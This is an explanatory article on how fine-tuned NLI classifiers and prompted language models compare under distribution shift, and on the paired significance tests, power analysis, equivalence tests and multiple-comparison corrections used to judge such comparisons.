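# Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models under distribution shift: comparisons and statistical tests

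## Fine-tuned classifiers, prompted models and distribution shift

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. Language models can do this in two ways. A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained model, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and is then trained further on labelled examples of one task. This training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that receives a description of the task along with the text, and its weights do not change.

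A fine-tuned classifier usually does better than a prompted model on text that resembles the classifier's training examples, but the prompted model often catches up or overtakes it on other text. Most of the comparisons use natural language inference (NLI) because it has plenty of labelled data and test sets that differ from that data in known ways.

### Natural language inference

An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to choose how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used to instruct their annotators. Their example hypotheses cover the three possible labels:

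- "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment: it must be true if the premise is.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral: it might be true or false.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction: the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. If there may have been two boats, the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their premises from photo captions, so that annotators could assume both sentences described the same scene.

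The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. Williams, Nangia and Bowman later built MultiNLI in much the same way (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations.

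For the test pairs in both corpora, four more people chose a label, and the majority of the five votes was used as the correct answer. An individual annotator's label matched that majority about 89% of the time, which limits how much a small difference between two very accurate models can mean. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 MultiNLI errors by Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in their study, and found some ambiguity in every one.

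### How the two kinds of model produce a label

Fine-tuning for NLI typically starts from an encoder such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa. An encoder is a network that turns a text into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and each vector depends on the whole text around its token. Researchers join the premise and the hypothesis into one input with a special token at the front. The vector at that front position feeds a small new classification layer, which computes a score s for each label. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities:

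pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The loss on a pair is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. After each batch, training adjusts the weights in the new layer and the encoder slightly to lower the loss. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, trained two encoders this way, ELECTRA-small with 14 million weights and RoBERTa-large with 355 million. Training each encoder took three passes over the data in batches of 32 pairs, or roughly 50,000 updates on SNLI.

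Joining the premise and hypothesis into one input improves accuracy because the encoder can compare their words directly. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, also tried encoding the two sentences separately. With BERT-base, a smaller and earlier encoder, accuracy on MultiNLI was 76.5% with separate inputs and 84% with the joined input.

A prompted model needs none of this, but the experimenter has to turn its output into a label. One way is to have the model write the label. Aluguvelly instructed GPT-4o-mini to output only one of the three labels, as a single word with no explanation, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0. The experimenter then needs a rule for any answer that is not one of the labels. Madaan and colleagues instead presented each pair as a multiple-choice question and chose the answer letter to which the model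 assigned the highest probability. This always yields a valid label but requires access to the model's probabilities.

A prompt may contain worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). Madaan and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families and found poor zero-shot accuracy on SNLI, MultiNLI and two harder NLI sets. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini, which has, scored 87.9% on SNLI zero-shot in Aluguvelly's study, so the weak zero-shot results do not carry over to instruction-trained models.

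### Shortcuts

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training pairs, and any feature in the text that correlates with a label can help, even if it is unrelated to meaning. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied word overlap between premise and hypothesis. A classifier can correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. But the same rule gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a classifier could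 handle them with a separate shortcut based on negation and keep the overlap rule.

A classifier can also ignore the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and two-word sequences, on hypotheses alone. A hypothesis alone should not reveal its label, yet fastText reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label yields 34.3%, according to Williams and colleagues. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%.

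The reason is the way people write sentences on request. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker asked to write something false about her added a "not", writing that she is *not* taking money for her sticks. Negation words still signal contradiction in recent work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tests a training method that gives less weight to pairs a hypothesis-only model can already solve. It lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the hypothesis-only model's top features for contradiction. Machine-written hypotheses have the same problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs that GPT-4 had generated.

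A high hypothesis-only score proves that the cues exist, but not that a classifier given both sentences relies on them. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, note that later work disputes how far such cues threaten robustness. Determining whether a classifier relies on a given shortcut requires test pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Three kinds of shift

Test data of that sort are one case of distribution shift, which Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, define as a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) applies a similar definition to three separate lines of research: new domains, biases in datasets and altered inputs. NLI studies use all three kinds of shift. In each, the inputs change while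 the rule that determines the correct label is supposed to stay the same.

**A new source or genre.** Williams and colleagues built a genre shift into MultiNLI. Its test data covers ten genres but its training data only five, which gives a "matched" test set from the training genres and a "mismatched" one from the others. The shift barely affected ESIM, a network that predates pretrained encoders, which scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched. But the same MultiNLI-trained network scored only 60.7% on SNLI's captions, where ESIM trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. A change of genre can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, and knowing only that the genre is new isn't enough to predict which.

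A **challenge set** is a test built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers, or so that earlier models fail. HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, targets the rule of predicting entailment from word overlap, along with two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer on half of the 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs in HANS. There are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, and guessing gives 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right where the rule works and mostly scored below 10% where it fails, which is very hard to explain unless they were using something like the rule. Larger encoders do better. Bhargava and colleagues' RoBERTa-large averaged about 80% on HANS and scored 90% on MultiNLI.

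Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) without a particular shortcut in mind. They had people write hypotheses against a live model until it erred or the writers ran out of attempts. Other people then checked that the model was wrong. Each of the three rounds used a stronger model, starting with BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa trained on the same two corpora scored 92.6% on SNLI, but 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds, where guessing gives 33%.

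Much of the below-chance accuracy on ANLI is explained by how the test set was selected. It includes only verified errors of a trained classifier, and fewer than one hypothesis in ten across the whole collection produced such an error. ANLI accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how often a classifier fails on text that was not selected against it. The test set also makes for an uneven comparison between fine-tuned encoders and prompted models, because its pairs were selected to be hard for the encoders and are hard for a prompted model only if it shares their weaknesses.

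WANLI, by Liu and colleagues, has some of the same lopsidedness. They selected MultiNLI pairs on which a RoBERTa-large classifier's predictions varied during training, used GPT-3 to write new pairs with the same patterns, and kept the half on which the classifier's predictions varied most. After crowdworkers labelled these, 107,885 pairs remained, 5,000 of them for testing. RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI scores 64.6% on the test pairs, where always answering "neutral" would score 48% because the labels are unbalanced. But RoBERTa-large trained on WANLI's own training pairs reaches only 75.4%, so a good part of the difficulty comes from the pairs themselves rather than from the shift.

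Aluguvelly took SNLI and MultiNLI pairs and replaced words with slang or emoji, or added a filler such as "tbh" to the hypothesis, while keeping the original labels. Each rewritten pair can be compared with its original, so a fall in accuracy cannot come from a harder sample of sentences. The method's weakness is that it assumes the labels are still correct after the rewrite. For example, the emoji rewrite can turn "man", "boy" and "guy" into the same symbol, which loses information that some pairs may depend on.

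What a test set represents depends on the classifier's training data:

| Test set | Classifier trained on SNLI | Classifier trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | in-distribution | new genre |
| MultiNLI, matched | new genre | in-distribution |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | new genre | new genre |
| HANS | challenge set | challenge set |
| ANLI | challenge set | challenge set |
| WANLI | challenge set, from a new source | challenge set, from a new source |

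### Out-of-distribution for whom?

The table could not include a column for prompted models because it is unclear which test sets are out of distribution for them. For a classifier this is clear, because the labelled pairs used in fine-tuning are public and anyone can compare a test set with them. This comparison ignores the encoder's earlier pretraining on general text. The developers of large language models mostly do not publish their training data, and Yang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to define an out-of-distribution example for such a model. SNLI may be as unfamiliar to GPT-4o-mini as HANS is, or the model's training text may contain both, which raises the separate problem of test data seen in pretraining.

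Comparisons therefore have to define "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" relative to the fine-tuned classifier, even when they report the prompted model's scores. If a prompted model scores 88% on the in-distribution set and 83% on the out-of-distribution set, the second set may be harder rather than less familiar to the model.

### Gap and drop

Two subtractions describe most of the results, and it is easy to confuse them. The gap compares two models on the same examples: the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy minus the prompted model's, in percentage points. The drop compares one model with itself: its accuracy on the original data minus its accuracy on the shifted data. With invented numbers:

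| | Original data | Shifted data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 92% | 84% | 8 |
| Prompted model | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Gap | 12 | 6 | |

The prompted model drops by 2 points and the classifier by 8, so one could fairly call the prompted model more stable. It is still the worse choice on the shifted data, where it scores 6 points lower than the classifier. The gap narrows by the difference between the two drops (8 − 2 = 6), so the prompted model overtakes the classifier only if that difference exceeds the original gap.

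A model can lose less accuracy than another under shift and still be less accurate. When Aluguvelly replaced words in SNLI with emoji, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell 3.7 points to 63.0%, while ELECTRA-small's fell 8.1 points to 80.9%. A model that guesses at random among SNLI's three labels would score 33% before and after, with no drop at all. Because a model with low initial accuracy has less to lose, some benchmark researchers prefer to measure effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts.

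## Testing a difference between two models on the same examples

On the 9,842 SNLI pairs in Aluguvelly's study, the fine-tuned ELECTRA-small scored 89.07% and GPT-4o-mini, prompted zero-shot, scored 87.90%, a gap of 1.17 points, or about 115 examples. Another sample of pairs would have given a somewhat different gap, perhaps one in GPT-4o-mini's favour. A significance test calculates how likely sampling would be to produce a gap at least this large if the two models were equally accurate.

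In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) suggests treating the test examples as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of similar examples. The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally accurate on that population. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

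These tests account only for random variation from sampling the test examples. Retraining the classifier with a different seed would also change the gap between the two models, and a test on one trained classifier cannot measure that variation.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for two models on the same examples is McNemar's test, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. It starts from a table that sorts the n examples by which models got them right:

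| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | a | b |
| Model 1 wrong | c | d |

Model 1's accuracy is (a + b)/n and model 2's is (a + c)/n, so the difference is (b − c)/n. The examples that both models get right cancel out, and the examples that both get wrong are in neither numerator. Only the discordant examples, b and c, provide information about which model is better.

If the models are equally accurate on the population, a discordant example is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The number that favour model 1 then follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and probability ½. The exact form of McNemar's test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as lopsided as the observed one. With k as the smaller of b and c, and C(b + c, j) as the number of ways to choose j examples from b + c:

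p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, k)] / 2^(b + c)

Suppose exactly one of the two models is correct on 12 examples, and these discordant examples split 10 to 2. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one, all 2^12 = 4,096 possible outcomes would be equally likely, and a given model would be correct on at most 2 of the 12 examples in 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 of them. The two-sided exact McNemar test doubles this count, so p = 158/4,096 = 0.039. If the discordant examples split evenly, p is 1.

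For larger counts, a normal curve approximates the binomial well. The number of heads in b + c fair tosses has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2, so b lies (b − c)/√(b + c) standard deviations from its mean. Squaring this gives (b − c)²/(b + c). The counts move in whole steps while the curve is smooth, and the usual correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring:

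χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p below 0.05. For the 10-to-2 split, the corrected statistic is 49/12 = 4.08 and p is 0.043, close to the 0.039 from the exact test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant examples and the corrected statistic otherwise. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does the same.

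Aluguvelly's study supplies a large case. On the emoji version of the SNLI pairs, ELECTRA-small scored 80.93%. A second version of the classifier, retrained on informal text and given inputs with the emoji turned back into words, scored 88.96%. It fixed 1,027 of the first version's errors. Accuracy rose by 8.03 points, which is about 790 examples, so it must also have made about 237 new errors. This agrees with the ratio of 4.3 to 1 that Aluguvelly reports. The two accuracies determine the rest of the table, give or take an example or two for rounding:

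| | Original classifier right | Original classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier right | 7,728 | 1,027 |
| Retrained classifier wrong | 237 | 850 |

The statistic is (790 − 1)²/1,264, or about 490. If the two versions were equally accurate, each would be right on about 632 of the 1,264 discordant examples, with a standard deviation of about 18. The retrained version was right on 1,027, about 22 standard deviations above 632. The calculation doesn't use the other 8,578 examples.

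The exact test assumes that outcomes on different examples are independent. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a Llama model, applies the test to individual tokens, but outcomes on tokens from the same sentence are unlikely to be independent. SNLI has a milder version of this problem because several hypotheses share a caption.

The test also measures only whether the models differ in overall accuracy. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared two detectors of biased sentences in news and obtained a corrected statistic of 5.723 (p = 0.0167). Ghosh took this as evidence that their false-positive rates, 15.6% and 5.7%, really differ. But the table counted errors of every type, and the detector with more false positives was more accurate overall (85.2% against 82.3%), so the significant result favours the detector Ghosh argued against. Testing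 the difference in false-positive rates would require a table built from the unbiased sentences alone.

### What pairing adds

Someone who has only the two accuracies must treat them as if each model had answered a separate sample of examples. The relevant quantity is the standard error, the typical amount by which a result varies from one sample to the next. For an accuracy p on n examples, the squared standard error is p(1 − p)/n, and for the difference between two independent accuracies the squares add up. For ELECTRA and GPT-4o-mini on the original SNLI pairs:

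SE = √[(0.8907 × 0.1093 + 0.8790 × 0.1210) / 9,842] = 0.00455

The gap of 1.17 points is 2.57 times this standard error of 0.455 points, so p is about 0.010 without pairing. Aluguvelly used McNemar's test, which is paired, and got p = 0.0036. The study lowered its significance threshold to 0.005 because it made ten such comparisons, so the difference is significant only with the paired test.

The unpaired calculation overstates the noise because the models tend to fail on the same examples. Aluguvelly does not report b and c for this comparison, but a difference of 115 examples and p = 0.0036 imply about 1,530 discordant examples, split roughly 824 to 709. If the two models' errors were unrelated, as the unpaired calculation in effect assumes, about 2,000 examples would be discordant.

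Miller expresses the same point as a formula. With SE_A and SE_B as the standard errors of the two accuracies and r as the correlation between the models' scores on individual examples:

SE² (paired) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the squared standard error by the fraction r. In the SNLI comparison r is about 0.24. (Miller's own illustration has a correlation of 0.5 and states a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

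The paired standard error also gives a confidence interval for the difference. From the discordant counts, it is

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

which comes to 0.40 points here. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.39 to 1.95 points. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, gives the strict meaning: if one drew many samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The unpaired interval is wider, at 0.28 to 2.06 points.

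Some researchers deliberately use the wider interval that comes from ignoring the pairing. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) treats paired runs as independent in several comparisons and describes this as erring on the side of caution. That description is right when the claim is that one model beats another, but a researcher who reads a non-significant result as a tie will find ties more easily this way.

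### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

McNemar's test relies on each example being either right or wrong. Researchers often report other metrics, and two resampling methods can test differences in nearly all of them.

The **sign-flip permutation test** suits any metric that is an average of scores on individual examples:

1. For each example, subtract model 2's score from model 1's. With right-or-wrong scoring, the result is 1, 0 or −1.
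2. Average these differences to get the observed difference.
3. For each example, toss a coin and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads.
4. Average again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.
5. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Reversing the sign of an example's score difference swaps the two models' labels for that example, which doesn't matter if the models are interchangeable. *evalci* tries every possible pattern of signs when there are 12 examples or fewer (at most 4,096 patterns) and draws random patterns otherwise. With right-or-wrong scoring, reversing the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only the discordant examples matter and the method reproduces the exact McNemar's test.

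F1 requires a change to this procedure. For one class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is its average over the classes. Precision's denominator is the number of times the model predicted the class, so the effect of one example on F1 depends on the model's answers to all the others, and there is no per-example score whose sign one could flip. In *Appendix*, a supplement that matches tests to metrics, Dror and Reichart (2018) therefore recommend a permutation test or the bootstrap for precision and F1. For accuracy and recall, they also accept a t-test.

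The solution is to swap the predictions themselves. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuned RoBERTa with several prompted models at classifying whether 900 Reddit comments about false claims expressed belief in the claim, corrected it or did neither. For each comment, they swapped the predictions of the two models being compared with probability one half, keeping the correct labels fixed, and then recomputed both macro-F1 scores. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the difference between the scores was at least as large as the observed difference.

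RoBERTa scored 0.62 and the best zero-shot model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.50. Fewer than one round in a thousand produced a difference that large. Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to get RoBERTa's predictions. They split the comments into five parts and labelled each part with a classifier trained on the other four. No classifier labelled a comment it had seen in training, so the test can use all 900 comments.

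The **paired bootstrap** imitates the drawing of new test sets:

1. Draw n examples at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both models' answers to each drawn example together, and compute the metric for each model on this new set.
3. Record the difference, and repeat thousands of times.
4. Sort the recorded differences. The middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

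These recorded differences centre on the observed difference δ, but under the null hypothesis they would centre on zero. To get a p-value, the researcher therefore subtracts δ from each one and counts how many of the results are at least as far from zero as δ. For a one-sided test, this is the same as counting recorded differences above 2δ.

Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024), in *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, applied the method to a contest to classify tweets about vaccines. On the 694 Spanish tweets, the best system had an F1 of 0.809 and the leading entry from another team had 0.741. The paired interval for the difference, 0.021 to 0.115, excludes zero, even though the systems' separate 95% intervals overlap (0.773 to 0.844 and 0.699 to 0.781). Readers often take such overlap as a sign that a difference could be due to chance.

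For plain accuracy on a large test set, the bootstrap and the standard-error formula give nearly the same interval, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary. The bootstrap's advantage is that the same few lines of code work for any metric. Dror and Reichart add that the test set must be large and varied enough to represent the population, since resampling cannot add kinds of text that the set lacks.

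### Did the gap change under shift?

A classifier may beat a prompted model significantly on the original data but not on the shifted data. These results do not establish that the shift narrowed the gap between the models, because neither test compared the gap on the original data with the gap on the shifted data.

In Aluguvelly's slang results, ELECTRA led GPT-4o-mini by 1.17 points on the original SNLI pairs (p = 0.0036) and by 0.64 points on the slang version (p = 0.12). Only the first lead is significant, but the gap shrank by just 0.53 points, and neither test addresses whether that change could be due to chance.

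The direct test uses a difference of differences. Each example has an original and a shifted version, and each model answers both, which makes four right-or-wrong results per example. For example i:

Dᵢ = (classifier − prompted model, shifted version) − (classifier − prompted model, original version)

If both models get the original right and only the prompted model gets the shifted version right, Dᵢ is (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1. The possible values run from −2 to 2. The average of Dᵢ over all examples is the change in the gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of Dᵢ divided by √n. To use the bootstrap instead, a researcher resamples whole examples, keeping each example's four results together. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) resamples this way, keeping all versions of an item together, to test how small changes to French inputs affect a single model, and the same method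 works for comparing two models.

The filler words in Aluguvelly's study had a much larger effect than the slang. ELECTRA's score fell 8.88 points to 80.19%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only 1.64 points to 86.26%. ELECTRA went from leading by 1.17 points to trailing by 6.07, a change of −7.24 points.

Aluguvelly does not report the per-example results needed for the exact standard error, but we can calculate an upper bound from the four accuracies. At most 23% of the original pairs and 34% of the pairs with filler words could be discordant, which would happen if the two models never failed on the same example. If the two per-example differences were also as negatively correlated as possible, the standard error of the change would be 1.06 points. Even in this worst case, the change is 6.8 standard errors and the 95% interval is about −9.3 to −5.2 points, so sampling variation in the test pairs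 does not explain the reversal of the gap.

The published accuracies are not enough to tell whether the 0.53-point change under slang is significant. It is significant at the 0.05 level only if its standard error is below 0.27 points, which requires Dᵢ to be nonzero on at most about 700 of the 9,842 examples. That may well be the case, since slang altered few of the predictions.

Often the shifted set contains entirely different examples, as when a classifier trained on MultiNLI is tested on HANS, so there is no Dᵢ to compute. Each gap still has its own paired standard error. Because the two sets are independent samples, the standard error of the change in the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

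### Power

A test can reject a true null hypothesis, which is a Type I error, or fail to reject a false one, which is a Type II error. *NLPStatTest* (2020) defines power as the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. Researchers commonly aim for power of at least 80%.

In a paired comparison, power depends on the number of discordant examples rather than on the size of the test set as such. With five discordant examples, even a 5-to-0 split gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625, so no outcome can reach 0.05. With six, only a clean sweep does. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment of different groups, lists how lopsided the true split has to be for 80% power:

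| Discordant examples | True split needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 6 | 96 : 4 |
| 9 | 91 : 9 |
| 12 | 87 : 13 |
| about 30 | 75 : 25 |

The normal approximation extends the list: 100 discordant examples need a split of about 64 to 36, and 1,500 need about 54 to 46.

The same limit can apply when researchers test averages instead of examples. Lee and colleagues also used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare their models' macro-F1 scores on the five cross-validation folds. RoBERTa beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in every fold, but the smallest possible p-value with five folds is again 0.0625, so, as they point out, no difference of any size could have been significant.

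Before running a comparison, a researcher can estimate the smallest difference that the test set would reveal with 80% power. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives this minimum detectable effect from the share of examples that are discordant:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(discordant share / n)

A paired test needs fewer examples to tell two models apart when they rarely disagree. Card and colleagues estimated a minimum detectable effect of 0.67 points for a new model against the best one on MultiNLI's 9,796 matched test sentence pairs. Their calculation assumes that the two models are both right or both wrong on about 94% of the sentence pairs, which is realistic for two strong fine-tuned encoders. With an unpaired test, the minimum detectable effect would be 1.08 points.

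A fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model are less alike. ELECTRA and GPT-4o-mini appear to have had different outcomes on about 16% of the SNLI pairs, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 1.1 points on a set of nearly the same size. Their gap was 1.17 points, so the study had only just enough examples to detect it reliably. Detecting a given difference takes almost three times as many examples when 16% of them are discordant as when 6% are.

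Low power makes real differences easy to miss and exaggerates those that reach significance. Card and colleagues simulated a test set of 500 examples with two models that agree on 90% of them and whose true accuracies differ by 2 points. About 50 examples are discordant, split 30 to 20 on average, and the power is only about 25%. A difference has to reach roughly 2.8 points to be significant on such a set, so every significant result in the right direction is too large. On average, the significant differences were 1.9 times the true difference. With 2,000 examples, the power was nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

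### A non-significant difference is not parity

A large p-value cannot show that two models are equally good, because the test may have too little power to detect a difference. On the roughly 300 comments about immigration in Lee and colleagues' study, RoBERTa led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.070 in macro-F1, with p = 0.078 before any correction for the number of tests. This does not show that the models tied, and Lee and colleagues labelled such results "not demonstrably significant".

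Other papers are less careful and treat a large p-value as evidence that two systems perform similarly. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues describe two runs by the same team on the 312 Basque tweets as similar because p was 0.21, but the interval for the difference in F1 runs from −0.037 to 0.091, so one run could still be substantially better. Aluguvelly writes that the retrained ELECTRA reached "statistical parity" with GPT-4o-mini on MultiNLI because p exceeded 0.24 on all five versions of the text.

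Evidence of parity requires an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes a margin M in advance, the largest difference that would make no practical difference, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

- The lower test has the null hypothesis that the gap is −M or less. It computes z = (gap + M)/SE.
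- The upper test has the null hypothesis that the gap is +M or more. It computes z = (M − gap)/SE.

If both values of z exceed 1.645, both tests reject at the 0.05 level, and the researcher can conclude that the true gap lies between −M and +M. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −M and +M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts 5% in one tail.

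On the 9,815 examples in the version of MultiNLI that combines slang, emoji and filler words, the retrained ELECTRA scored 82.12% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81.53%, a gap of 0.59 points. Aluguvelly does not give the discordant counts, so the standard error has to be calculated with the unpaired formula, which gives 0.55 points. The paired standard error would be somewhat smaller if the models tend to fail on the same examples, but the reported p-value, above 0.24, means it cannot be below about 0.49.

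| Margin | Lower test | Upper test | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | z = 2.89, p = 0.002 | z = 0.75, p = 0.23 | No |
| 2 points | z = 4.71, p < 0.001 | z = 2.56, p = 0.005 | Yes |

The data establish parity with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1 point, because they are compatible with a classifier that is 1.5 points better. A standard error of 0.49 would not change either conclusion. Choosing the 2-point margin after seeing these numbers would prove nothing, since a wide enough margin will always establish parity.

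The size of the test set limits how small an equivalence margin is worth testing. Here the 90% interval extends 0.9 points to each side, so the test could not establish equivalence within a smaller margin even if the two models had scored the same. An 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 1 point when the true gap is zero would require up to 25,000 test examples, about two and a half times as many as MultiNLI provides.

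A company that wants to replace an expensive prompted model with a small classifier needs to know that the classifier isn't much worse, but not whether it's better. The lower test alone, known as a non-inferiority test, is enough for this. With a 1-point margin, the retrained ELECTRA passes it on the combined version (p = 0.002) but not on the original MultiNLI pairs (p = 0.12), where it scored 0.36 points below GPT-4o-mini.

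### Objections to p-values

Bestgen objects that a significance test reduces a measurement to a yes or no, and that a yes may be worthless because, with enough examples, any difference is significant, however small. Bestgen recommends that researchers report the difference and its confidence interval, then argue about whether a difference of that size matters.

One of Bestgen's examples compares systems that detect sentiment in laptop reviews. A system based on BERT was almost 5 points more accurate than an older one, MemNet, and the difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 8 points, so the true advantage could be large, or too small to justify the BERT system's greater size. The significance test alone does not distinguish between these possibilities.

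The first defence of testing is that a confidence interval contains the test. As Bestgen acknowledges, a difference is significant at 0.05 if its 95% interval excludes zero, so a reader can get a yes or no from the interval just as easily. Too much data is also not the typical problem in language research. Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of improvement on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MultiNLI. Most of the papers had reported no significance test on the test set. From the typical size of improvements and the typical agreement between models, Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claims had adequate power and that about half would have been significant. For those papers, even a crude yes-or-no test would have been better than printing the highest score in bold.

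Bestgen also shows that p-values can be unstable. In a study of emotion in tweets, Bestgen removed components from a system one at a time and repeated the cross-validation 20 times with different random splits. For three of the six comparisons, between three and seven of the 20 repetitions gave a significant difference, so the conclusion depended on the split. The confidence intervals also varied, but they consistently gave little reason to think the components mattered, since the observed difference never exceeded 0.018 in correlation and the lower limit never rose above 0.007.

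This is a good argument for reporting intervals, but it doesn't make tests redundant. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance is a stricter way to show that a difference is too small to matter than looking at an interval afterwards. Advocates of tests and of intervals both want papers to report the size of the difference, its uncertainty and what size would matter. Publishing b, c and n would satisfy either group, since readers could then compute the test, the interval and the equivalence test for the difference in accuracy without guessing the standard error.

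Another objection is that the tests treat the examples as a random sample, but it is not obvious what population a template-generated set such as HANS is a sample of. More pairs from the same templates will shrink the p-value without adding any new sentence patterns. The result is therefore best read as applying only to further examples produced in the same way. ELECTRA's 6-point deficit with filler words is solid evidence about SNLI pairs with those fillers, but its p-value doesn't show how the two models would compare on real messages from teenagers, or under any other shift that Aluguvelly did not test.

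## Correcting for many comparisons

Comparisons between fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models usually involve more than one test, and each extra model, test set or training method adds more. Aluguvelly compared the original and retrained versions of ELECTRA with GPT-4o-mini on five versions of the SNLI pairs, which makes ten tests. The same study also compared four ways of preparing a classifier for informal text, which gives six pairs and, across five versions of the text, 30 tests.

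A test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive when the two models are equally accurate. If m tests are independent and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 40% for ten tests and 79% for 30. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that it is 99.4% for 100 tests, with five false positives expected.

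### Two error rates

A correction applies to a family of tests and limits one of two error rates. The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. If one of 20 significant results is a false positive, the family contains a family-wise error, and the share of false discoveries is 5%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes the false discovery rate as the usual choice for exploratory work with many tests.

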